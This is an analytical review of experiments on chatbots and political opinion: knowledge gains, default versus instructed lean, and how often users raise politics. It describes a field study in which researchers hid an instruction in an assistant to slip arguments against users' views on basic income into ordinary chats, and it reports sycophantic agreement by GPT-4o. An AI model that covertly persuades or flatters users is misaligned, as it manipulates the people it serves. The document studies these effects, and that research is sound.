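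*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 1,147 people in the UK researched political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine. Each person researched two topics, chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Their answers on the other two topics showed how answers changed without research.

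Researching the topics made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The effect was 0.26 on the scale of the team's statistical model, which does not convert directly into points on the seven-point answer scale. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. People who used a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for those who used search.

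The trial also measured attitudes by asking participants to rate progressive and conservative statements on each topic, such as whether prisons should rehabilitate or punish. Researching a topic increased agreement with the progressive statements and reduced agreement with the conservative ones, an effect of 0.23. Again, the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16.

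Compared with people who did no research, chatbot users moved to the left, but people who used a search engine moved about as far in the same direction. On these topics, most of the shift may have come from looking things up, and little from anything particular to chatbots. Without the search engine group, the researchers would have seen only a leftward shift among chatbot users, much as Potter's and Frantzi's teams did, and could easily have attributed it to the models' default lean.

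The result does not rule out a modest extra effect, since the upper end of the interval, 0.16, is about 70% as large as the average effect of research on attitudes. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that differences within 0.05 of zero were too small to matter. For knowledge, they treat the fact that the interval covers this whole range as support for "no difference". But the interval would have to fit inside the range to demonstrate equivalence, and it is more than twice as wide.

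Search is not a neutral baseline either. The pages people found may have leaned left, or the facts about these four topics may have favoured progressive positions. The chatbots and search engines had similar effects in the trial, which could mean that neither source was slanted or that both were. Many search engines now also show AI summaries, so the same comparison might give a different result today. The participants were also researching factual claims, which leaves less room for a model's opinions than an open discussion of two presidential candidates.

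In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, the team compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to persuade or to flatter the user. These instructions made no clear difference to how much people learned. This result is compatible with the large effects of instructed persuasion in other studies. The persuasive version could use only accurate information. It was also randomly assigned a side to argue, so its effects on attitudes could cancel out when averaged across both sides. Belief in true and false statements does not measure whether people moved toward the assigned side.

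The Institute also surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election. People who had used chatbots for political information split almost evenly on whether the replies had influenced their perspective. Of those who reported a liberal or a conservative influence, 63% said it was liberal. But someone who used only a chatbot cannot know how a search engine would have affected their views, so these answers cannot show whether the chatbots informed people or pulled them toward one political side.

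The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the research for general readers, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. It bases this conclusion on the results for knowledge and does not discuss the shift in attitudes. Equal gains in knowledge are good evidence that these chatbots did not misinform people more than search did. They are weaker evidence about default lean, because a model can teach people true facts that mostly favour one side.

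## Experiments that test default and instructed models side by side

An experiment with both unsteered and steered conditions can show how much of a chatbot's influence depends on an instruction. Participants are randomly assigned to a condition, and the topics and questions are the same in both, so a difference in their answers should come from the prompt. Three experiments include both conditions. In the unsteered condition, Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect, while Shu and colleagues and Frantzi and colleagues found small shifts to the left.

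### How the experiments worked

Aldahoul and colleagues recruited 1,523 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. By their own description, 610 were Democrats, 550 Republicans and 363 independents. Each person considered one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic separately, a computer picked one of six conditions at random:

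- an unsteered model with a conservative lean on that topic;
- an unsteered model with a liberal lean on that topic;
- a conservative-leaning model told to argue the conservative side;
- a liberal-leaning model told to argue the liberal side;
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet, told to present both sides;
- no conversation.

People talked with the model for three minutes and then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal. They did not know which model they were talking to or what instructions it had. The researchers chose the models for each topic using issue scores from their own audit. On guns, the conservative-leaning models included Phi 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning models included GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

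The main strength of this design is that it used the same kind of conversation with both liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning models. If every model leaned left, a leftward shift could come from the lean or simply from discussing the topic. With both kinds of model, if default lean persuades, people who talked with the conservative-leaning models should have given more conservative answers than people who talked with the liberal-leaning ones.

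Shu and colleagues tested written summaries instead of conversations. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and the others read default, liberal or conservative summaries by GPT-4o. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. All the summaries were factually accurate.

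Afterwards, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

The spoken experiment by Frantzi and colleagues had the smallest difference between its steered and unsteered prompts. The steered prompts added only two sentences, which assigned the position. In every conversation, GPT-4o opened with the same cheerful question about whether the person thought feminism had gone too far or not far enough. This was also the only one of the three experiments to compare each person's opinion before and after.

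The table shows the main results. The figures for the first experiment are odds ratios for giving the conservative answer, so a number below 1 means a shift to the left.

| | Aldahoul and colleagues | Shu and colleagues | Frantzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | No conversation, or a balanced one | Readers of Wikipedia | People who recorded their own views |
| Unsteered | 0.97 (conservative-leaning models), 0.99 (liberal-leaning models) | 0.14 SD to the left | 0.37 points to the left |
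| Liberal side assigned | 0.65 | 0.28 SD to the left | 0.96 points to the left |
| Conservative side assigned | 2.16 | 0.13 SD to the right | 0.38 points to the right |

### What the instruction added

In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, whether an unsteered model leaned conservative or liberal made no detectable difference. The odds ratio between the two groups was 0.98 (interval 0.82 to 1.17), and the estimated movement toward the model's side was −0.2 percentage points. Telling the models to argue their side multiplied the odds ratio by 3.36 (interval 2.46 to 4.61) and added 10.6 percentage points of movement toward that side.

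The same paper's abstract reports that people shifted toward their model's measured position "by 3.5 percentage points on average". This figure combines steered and unsteered conversations, so it depends on how many of each the researchers ran. The published effects imply that they steered about 35% of the conversations with leaning models, because 35% of the 10.4-point steered effect plus 65% of the −0.2-point unsteered effect comes to 3.5 points. The average would have been about 10 points if they had steered every conversation and about zero if they had steered none. The 3.5 points therefore reflect an effect of the instructions, and it is a mistake to cite them as the effect of default lean.

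The pooled effect did not vary detectably with people's trust in chatbots, familiarity with them or interest in politics, but people moved less when the model argued against their own party. This last result contradicted the team's prediction and its pilot study, and the team wants it replicated before relying on it.

The shifts Shu and colleagues found were small on the original scale. Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, where 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal. Readers of the default summaries averaged 3.57, those of the liberal version 3.67 and those of the conservative version 3.36. Shu and colleagues describe the default effect as comparable in size to the effects of deliberately slanted text. That is true of the conservative version, but the liberal version moved readers twice as far from the Wikipedia average as the default did.

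The evidence for the default effect is also weak. If the four groups were about equal in size, the effect's confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27 SD. In separate analyses of liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them, while the liberal version moved all three to the left.

The study may have detected no effect within groups only because each group was smaller than the full sample. Dividing a sample into three makes each estimate about 1.7 times less precise, so an effect of 0.1 points in every group would usually go undetected. But the team's Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for no effect against evidence for some effect, gave moderate support to no effect in each group.

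These results are hard to reconcile, because the effects within the groups should average to roughly the overall effect. One possible explanation is that, by chance, more liberals read the default version than read Wikipedia. The experiment compared opinions only after reading, so such an imbalance would look like an effect of the text.

Frantzi and colleagues have firmer evidence of a shift because they knew where each person started. Their estimate of 0.37 points applies to someone at the midpoint of the scale. The effect was 0.12 points larger for each point closer to "too far" that a person started, so someone who started at 8 would have moved about 0.7 points to the left, relative to the control group, and someone who started at 2 would hardly have moved.

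The chatbot accounts for only part of the leftward shift in this experiment. People in the control group, who only recorded their own views, moved 0.22 points to the left, compared with 0.54 points for people who had an unsteered conversation. Thinking aloud about feminism, or answering the same question a second time, seems to have moved people left.

The instruction changed how the model argued as well as what it argued. An AI judge found that the model responded to the person's reasons in 74% of unsteered conversations, 85% of conversations where it supported "not far enough" and 52% of conversations where it supported "too far". The gap was widest among people who disagreed with the model. It responded to the reasons of 24.5% of them when it supported "too far" and 82.7% when it supported "not far enough".

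### Separating drift from instruction

Steered conditions can give an estimate of what an unsteered model would do, if one assumption holds. Suppose that talking with a model moves opinion by an amount *d*, whatever its instructions, and that an instruction to take a side adds a push of size *f* toward that side. With movement to the left counted as positive,

shift when told to argue the left = *d* + *f*

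shift when told to argue the right = *d* − *f*

The default drift, *d*, is half the sum of the two shifts, and the instructed force, *f*, is half the difference between them. This assumes that an instruction has an equally strong effect in both directions.

Frantzi and colleagues found shifts of 0.96 points to the left and 0.38 to the right. The drift is therefore (0.96 − 0.38) / 2 = 0.29 points to the left, or −0.29 on the paper's scale, where lower numbers mean "not far enough". The force is (0.96 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.67 points. The unsteered conversations moved people by −0.37, well within the margin of error of the predicted −0.29.

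The other two experiments allow the same test. For the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, the table uses the natural logarithms of the odds ratios, because odds ratios multiply instead of adding. The last column averages the two unsteered groups.

| | Told to argue the left | Told to argue the right | Implied drift | Implied force | Measured unsteered shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues (points) | +0.96 | −0.38 | +0.29 | 0.67 | +0.37 |
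| Shu and colleagues (SD) | +0.28 | −0.13 | +0.08 | 0.21 | +0.14 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues (log odds) | +0.43 | −0.77 | −0.17 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

For the history summaries, the implied drift is in the same direction as the measured shift but only about half as large. With around 480 readers for each version, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

For the four policy topics, the calculation implies a drift to the right that multiplies the odds of a conservative answer by about 1.18, but the unsteered conversations show no drift. A rough estimate from the published intervals suggests that sampling error alone would rarely produce such a large mismatch. More likely, the conservative and liberal instructions were not equally strong. Compared with unsteered conversations, conservative steering multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.2, while liberal steering multiplied the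 odds of a liberal answer by 1.5.

The unsteered conditions are needed to tell whether chatbots move people to the right by default, because the stronger effect of conservative steering is only weak evidence of that. Likewise, when Lin's team had chatbots argue for Harris and Trump, the pro-Harris chatbots had the stronger effect, but this is weak evidence that chatbots move people to the left by default.

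In all three experiments, the conservative instruction moved people further from the unsteered result than the liberal instruction did. In the conversations about feminism, the conservative instruction moved them 0.75 points and the liberal one 0.59. For the history summaries, the shifts were 0.21 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale. The liberal instruction may add less because an ordinary answer already contains many of the same arguments, or people who start left of the middle may have more room to move right. Only the experiment on the four policy topics shows the difference clearly, so the pattern may not be general.

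Even where the calculation works, it does not identify a lean, because the drift *d* includes everything the conversations have in common, such as facts about the topic and any wish to give the socially approved answer. The close match in the feminism experiment shows that the effects of the prompts roughly add up, but not how much of the 0.37 points came from GPT-4o's own tendencies.

### How small an effect the null result rules out

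The interval for the unsteered models is easier to judge in percentage points. Aldahoul and colleagues equate an odds ratio of 1.48 with a shift of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's side. The natural logarithm of 1.48 is 0.39, so one unit of log odds corresponds to about 9 points in this experiment. By that conversion, the interval of 0.82 to 1.17 runs from about 1.8 points away from the model's side to about 1.4 points toward it.

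The paper compares its pooled effect with earlier estimates for campaign advertisements, which also help in interpreting the null result. One study found that advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Another found effects of 2.3 points for contests below the presidential level in 2018, 1.2 points for such contests in 2020 and 0.8 points for the 2020 presidential race. The null result's upper limit of 1.4 points rules out an effect as large as the 2018 figure but not the other three, so an unsteered model could still have as large an effect as a typical campaign advertisement. The comparison is loose because these studies measured votes, not policy opinions.

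Aldahoul and colleagues emphasise that their interval excludes the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, an odds ratio of 1.56, or about 4 points. That threshold is larger than any of the advertising effects and the 3.5 points the paper presents as politically important. Excluding it therefore doesn't by itself rule out effects that matter, so the interval's actual range is more informative.

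The team had planned to recruit up to 2,000 people but stopped early because recruiting more had almost no chance of producing a significant unsteered effect. Stopping for this reason cannot create a false positive, though it makes a study slightly more likely to end on a low estimate. Another 500 people would have lowered the upper limit only from about 1.4 to 1.2 points. The team would have needed roughly 8,000 participants to reliably detect a true effect of 1 point.

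The result also holds without the chats in which the participant never typed anything. The odds ratio for the unsteered models is then 1.02, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.23.

### A lean that both groups of models share

The ratio of 0.98 compares people who talked with conservative-leaning models to people who talked with liberal-leaning ones, so it would also be close to 1 if both groups of models had moved people left by the same amount. This is a realistic possibility, because all five newer models leaned liberal overall when Aldahoul and colleagues replayed real users' questions. One of the five was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as a conservative-leaning model in the experiment.

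Finding a shared effect requires comparing each unsteered group with people who had no conversation or a balanced one. The ratios from these comparisons were 0.97 for the conservative-leaning models and 0.99 for the liberal-leaning ones. Both are slightly to the left of no effect, but neither difference is statistically significant.

The intervals for these comparisons leave more room for an effect, however. They run from 0.81 to 1.17 for the conservative-leaning models and from 0.82 to 1.19 for the liberal-leaning ones. If half of people would otherwise choose the conservative answer, a ratio of 0.81 would lower that share to about 45%. The experiment therefore cannot exclude a shared leftward shift of several points. The shift of 1.5 to 2.3 points toward Biden that Potter's team found would fit within these limits, as would all the advertising effects.

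One of the paper's robustness checks does not settle whether the models share a lean. The ratio stayed at 0.98 when the team limited the baseline either to people who had no conversation or to people who had a balanced one. But the ratio compares the two groups of models with each other, so changing the baseline should hardly affect it, whether or not the models share a lean.

The null result is good evidence that, in a short chat, replacing a liberal-leaning model with a conservative-leaning one makes little difference to people's answers. But it is much weaker evidence about whether talking with today's chatbots, most of which lean left, moves people to the left at all.

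A common conversion divides the logarithm of an odds ratio by 1.81 to give an effect in standard deviations. By that conversion, these intervals allow a shared leftward shift of at most about 0.11 SD. The other two experiments estimated shifts of about 0.14 SD, but with intervals that reach almost to zero. A shift of 0.05 to 0.1 SD would fit all three experiments, so their results conflict less than "no effect" and "significant effect" suggest.

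### Whether the unsteered models showed their lean

A lean can persuade only if it appears in the conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues report that 60% of steered conversations and 50% of unsteered ones "ended on the model's advocated side", and they present this as a check that the steering worked. If the figures describe what the models said, the unsteered models expressed their measured lean no more often than chance, so the experiment did not really test whether an expressed lean persuades.

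But the paper does not define the measure, and the figures may describe the participants' answers instead. If the unsteered models had no effect, about half of participants would agree with their model's side, since the experiment included models on both sides. The 10-point gap between steered and unsteered conversations also nearly equals the 10.6-point effect on opinion.

The results by developer point the same way. The share was 69% for Mistral's models and 67% for Meta's, which the paper calls liberal-leaning choices on guns and immigration. It was 40% for Anthropic's and 36% for Microsoft's, which the paper calls conservative-leaning ones. This is what one would expect if participants tended to prefer the liberal answer whichever model they talked with. If the figures do describe participants' answers, they repeat the main result and don't show what the unsteered models said.

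There are other reasons to doubt that much of the lean came through. The researchers chose models by how they answered survey questions while pretending to be voters, and some had no stable position outside that role. GLM 5 Turbo was chosen as a conservative-leaning model on immigration, where it had scored well to the right of strong Republicans. But it took a side on only 19% of the survey items when the researchers reworded the request to play a voter, and on none when they dropped the role. Four of the ten models that the paper names for guns and immigration took a side on fewer than half the items under at least one alternative prompt.

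On policing, one of the models chosen as conservative-leaning was Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which scored 0.44, almost the same as the median voter's 0.43. Even if it had expressed that position in every chat, it would have given the median voter little reason to move right.

The setting may also have encouraged balance. A sample screen in the paper lists suggested requests for the chatbot, which are to explain the proposal, list pros and cons, debate the question or say who supports and opposes it. Most of these give a model much less opportunity to favour one side than a request for its opinion would.

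An unsteered model may also adopt the user's views instead of expressing its own. In the feminism experiment, the AI judge found excessive agreement or softened disagreement in 98% of unsteered conversations and about 87% of steered ones. People in that experiment still moved to the left on average, even though a model that agreed with everyone might barely move average opinion. The judge's rating of agreeableness did not predict how far people moved.

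The judge in that study also had to name the position the model was leading the person toward. Those answers would have directly measured whether GPT-4o showed a lean without instructions, but Frantzi and colleagues do not report them.

The history experiment has the best evidence that its readers saw a lean. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events, such as protests against unions and riots targeting Black people, also tended to have a liberal framing. The framing remained when they used a simpler prompt that didn't assign the role of historian and teacher. Everyone who read the default version also saw the same text, whereas people in the chats could steer the conversation away from anything slanted.

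### Comparison groups, questions and topics

The experiments gave their comparison groups different amounts of information. The control group in the feminism experiment heard no arguments, so the 0.37-point shift includes the effect of hearing about the topic at all. Shu and colleagues gave their comparison group Wikipedia's account of the same events, which removes most of that effect but makes the result depend on any lean in Wikipedia. If the articles lean left, the default summaries are further left than the measured difference suggests. If the articles lean right, a neutral summary might also have produced a shift to the left.

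Aldahoul and colleagues included one group that had a balanced conversation and another that had no conversation. The two groups had similar results, with an odds ratio of 1.03, which suggests that simply discussing a proposal did not move people far in one direction. But the 90% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.27, so an effect of several points remains possible.

The questions also differed in sensitivity. The scale used for feminism could register a small shift in anyone's opinion. The choice between "support" and "oppose" detected the effect of steering, but it would have missed any shift too small to make someone change sides.

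The feminism experiment may have had the opposite problem. Its second question began by asking people to reconsider their view given the conversation or reflection exercise they had just completed. Some may have taken this as a hint to change their answer. The control group saw the same wording, but people who had just finished a ten-minute discussion could have felt more pressure to show that it had affected them.

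The choice of topic may matter even more. Most Americans have heard arguments about guns, taxes and immigration for years and know which party is on which side, but few have a settled view of a strike in 1919. The historical account may have been new to many readers, and they had fewer party cues to help them notice or resist its framing. Fisher's team suggested the same explanation for the effects of its slanted chatbots on little-known policies. Exposure times also differed, with three minutes per topic in the policy experiment and about ten in the spoken one.

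No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. The most plausible explanation is that the unsteered policy chats had little consistent slant, while the history summaries had a mild one that readers could not avoid. Labelling the existing chat transcripts for slant would test the first half of this explanation without new participants.

All three experiments measured opinion immediately after a single session. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, called its effects modest but said they "could compound" for frequent users, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade, as the effects of advertisements do, but think regular use could renew a small effect or add to it. Effects would add up only if people kept encountering the same slant and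 kept responding to it. A second summary with the same emphasis may have less effect than the first because the reader already knows the argument.

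## A field experiment on covert persuasion, and how often politics comes up

In nearly every persuasion experiment described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic. Outside a study, people choose their own topics, and many may never raise politics. Velez and colleagues therefore built a working assistant, hid a persuasive instruction in it and let registered voters use it for whatever they liked. They tested instructed persuasion, but their results also show how rarely a political message reaches a chatbot's users, which limits the influence of default lean too.

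### How the field experiment worked

In the summer of 2026, the team emailed about 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant offered web search, file upload, voice conversations and a daily news digest. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import a document describing their preferences.

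For the first four weeks, the team paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the assistant and come to trust it. It then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached;
- 1,106 used the ordinary assistant;
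- 632 used the ordinary assistant and, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

This stage ran for eight weeks, from August 5 to September 28. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations on any subject.

The team chose basic income because few Americans have a settled opinion on it and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. In the hidden instruction, the team told the model to watch for those subjects, mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. The model was to do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fit. Supporters of basic income got arguments against it, opponents got arguments for it, and people with no view got arguments for a randomly chosen side.

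### How much of the message arrived

The team expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the team then added an economics story to the daily digest and put suggested conversation topics about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income. The team estimates that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

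The model raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Some of these mentions did not argue the assigned side. By the time the final survey opened, 44% of the group had had at least one conversation in which the model did so, and the group averaged 1.2 such conversations per person. What the paper calls "eight weeks of stealth persuasion" therefore included very little persuasion. The typical participant received no argument, and many of those who did got it in the last three weeks.

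### The effect on opinion

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income. The third group answered them again after its overt conversation, and the control group after a chat about autumn. The table shows the effects of both kinds of persuasion, with opinion shifts measured toward the side the model argued for.

| | Hidden instruction for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
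|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 (interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The overt conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as the hidden instruction did. The covert effect is only just statistically significant, with p = 0.025 on a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the expected direction. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.05. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, the team detected no effect and saw no clear sign of one building up.

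The models could persuade people. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The difference between covert and overt persuasion must therefore come mostly from how the message was delivered.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Velez and colleagues explain the difference with an account of persuasion they trace to the political scientist John Zaller, in which people must both receive a message and accept it. In a laboratory experiment, nearly everyone receives the message, so the result mostly reflects acceptance. In the field experiment, among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the estimated effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.068 SD among the people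 reached (interval 0.000 to 0.136). That is double the original estimate, but still less than a fifth of the effect in the overt conversation.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference between the overt and covert effects. The team measured the overt effect immediately, but respondents could have seen a covert argument weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation within 24 hours of that survey that gave the chatbot an opening to mention basic income. In this group, the estimated effect among those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. The comparison is only suggestive, because these respondents were not a random subset and the chatbot did not always mention basic income when it had an opening.

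If these figures are taken at face value, three factors explain the tenfold difference. About half the group never received an argument, the effect roughly halved with time, and even a recent covert argument had only about two-fifths of the effect of an overt conversation. That weaker effect is unsurprising, since a couple of sentences in an answer about household budgets leave out most of what a full debate would contain.

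The team also tested whether people who received more arguments changed their opinions more. It replayed each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

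This is weak evidence against a dose effect. If every persuasive conversation had contributed equally to the overall shift of 0.034 SD, the top third would have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is nearly three times that difference. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a second argument adds nothing or as much as the first.

### How long the shifts lasted

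Velez and colleagues planned to survey participants again four weeks after the final survey, but dropped the plan because the first effect was so small. They therefore have no estimate of how long the overt or the covert shift on basic income lasted.

They have a longer record from a pilot on the same platform. In late July, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half of the participants, a hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media is good for mental health. The model gave the other half a balanced account. The table shows the difference in opinion between the halves.

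| Time since the first survey | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| First survey, with the instruction still active | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 |

The decline over roughly the first month resembles the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, with about 40% of the effect remaining. By nine weeks, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect on one belief lasted better than the rest, as people who had heard the one-sided case were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful eight weeks after the first survey. They may have remembered a claim about the evidence for longer than they held the attitude it supported.

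The team did not preregister the pilot, and it covers one topic, but it is relevant to whether small effects add up. If a shift loses more than half its size within two months, a chatbot has to keep renewing it to build a larger one. Most people in the main experiment received no arguments in that time.

### What users noticed

The hidden instruction made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased (0.12 SD) and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably differ from the control group's. The evidence of a commercial cost therefore comes from what people said they would do.

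Participants may have been more alert than ordinary users, because the consent form said they might encounter persuasive information. In other experiments, warnings about bias or persuasion reduced a chatbot's influence, so the covert effect might be somewhat larger among people who weren't warned. But several features of the study probably increased the effect, including the payments, the added economics prompts and the choice of an issue on which opinions are easy to change.

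### What the result says about default lean

The field experiment does not measure default lean. The researchers assigned the side, which differed from person to person, and all three groups used the same two models. If the models' ordinary answers moved people to the left, they did so in every group, so the effect cancelled out when the groups were compared.

Measuring the effect of a chatbot's political lean would have required a group with no chatbot, or random assignment to models with different leans. Participants chose between DeepSeek and Claude themselves, so a difference between the two sets of users could reflect who preferred which model. Following the control group's opinions over time wouldn't isolate the effect either, because news and conversations with other people would also change them.

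Among participants given the ordinary assistant, fewer than 1% had a conversation in which the model argued against their view of basic income. Any lean the models had on this issue therefore almost never reached someone whose mind it could have changed.

The covert effect might also serve as an upper limit on the effect of a default lean. A model instructed to push a position should push harder than one that merely tends toward it, and even the instructed model moved opinion by no more than about 0.07 SD. This reasoning works fairly well for a policy that users seldom ask about, but it is much weaker for topics they raise themselves. The instructed model had to wait for a suitable opening, and then it added a sentence or two to an answer about something else. When someone asks about taxes, a model with a lean on taxes can slant the whole answer, and the reader is already interested in the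 topic.

A lean can also affect many issues at once, although this adds less than one might expect. Suppose a chatbot moves its users 0.01 SD to the left on each of 20 issues. On a score that averages all 20, people differ less than they do on any single question, so the same movement counts for more. If the answers to any two questions correlate at 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is

√((1 + 19 × 0.2) / 20) ≈ 0.49

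The shift on the overall score is then 0.01 / 0.49, or about 0.02 SD. Covering 20 issues instead of one only doubles the effect in this example.

The experiment also suggests that a model's ordinary tendencies can affect how well it follows a covert instruction. Under the first draft of the instruction, the model brought up basic income in 8 of 40 test conversations when told to support it and in 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. The team revised the wording to reduce the gap, but in the experiment itself the supportive version still averaged 3.0 mentions per person and the opposing version 1.8. The opposing version often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it. A default lean toward basic income could explain this, but another possible explanation is that it is more natural in conversation to bring up a policy as a possible solution to someone's problem than to bring one up only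 to reject it.

### How often conversations turn to politics

The reach of a chatbot's political lean depends on how often users raise politics. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which reports that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week of late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and that only 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting.

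Political conversations become much more common near a vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. In the previous cycle, the election-related share of activity across the company's products rose from less than 0.5% to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*.

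A narrower definition gives a much lower figure for politics as a whole. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which the newsletter Free Systems published in 2026, uses a public dataset from Anthropic that sorts conversations by their main subject. In April and May, politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. The May primaries raised politics' share by about 20% in the states that held them.

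Neither definition closely matches how often users are exposed to a political lean. The broad one includes help with government services, where a lean is unlikely to appear, and the narrow one could miss a question about rent control if the system classifies it as housing. Conversations about a particular issue are an even smaller share. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

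Users mostly want information from political conversations with chatbots. In the Free Systems analysis, nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. A chatbot's default lean would therefore reach users mainly through what its explanations emphasise.

The exception is contests that get little attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding. This matters for the acceptance step of the receive-then-accept account. Velez and colleagues expect people who discuss politics with a chatbot to be highly engaged and so hard to persuade. But an engaged voter may know nothing about two candidates for a county court, and may accept whatever the chatbot emphasises. Average figures for all political conversations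 could understate chatbots' influence on these votes.

### Why surveys give higher figures

Surveys count people instead of conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that the share of US adults who have used AI for election-related information ranges across surveys from 8% (Pew Research Center) to 40% (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center).

Three other surveys help explain the spread. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* reports a survey from September 2025. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey by the polling firm Change Research, which asked 1,892 registered voters how they planned to learn about candidates.

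| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Using chatbots for any purpose | 49% of adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Using chatbots to get news | 13% of adults |
| Verasight | Ever using language models to learn about politics | 47% of adults |
| Verasight | Doing so at least once a week | 24% of adults |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% of registered voters |

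Much of the variation comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what a filibuster is has used a language model to learn about politics, but may not get news from one or plan to consult one about candidates. The samples probably differ too. If 49% of adults use chatbots at all, it seems unlikely that 47% had used one for politics several months earlier. Verasight recruits some of its panel through online targeting, which may reach heavier users of AI, and some respondents may have counted AI summaries in search results. For the same reasons, the 40% figure looks high as a measure of deliberate chatbot use.

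Small shares of conversations can still add up to a large share of people. If a fraction p of conversations concern elections, and everyone is equally likely to bring them up, the chance that a person has at least one such conversation in n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.51% and n at 100, the result is 40%. Real use is less even, because some people discuss politics often and others never do. In the field experiment, for example, the covert group averaged about two mentions of basic income per person. If these had been spread at random, nearly 90% of the group would have seen at least one, but only 60% did.

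The people who use chatbots may also not be the voters most open to changing their votes. In the Change Research poll, 9% of voters who were undecided about Congress expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. Figures from Claude may also not apply to other chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of adults use Claude and 44% use ChatGPT. The best available estimate of the political share of ChatGPT conversations is 3.5%, from Aldahoul and colleagues' classification of an older collection.

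### AI summaries in search results

More people read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the summaries, and another 10% were not sure. An earlier Pew survey, which the Algorithms+Elections Project cites, found that 65% encounter the summaries at least sometimes.

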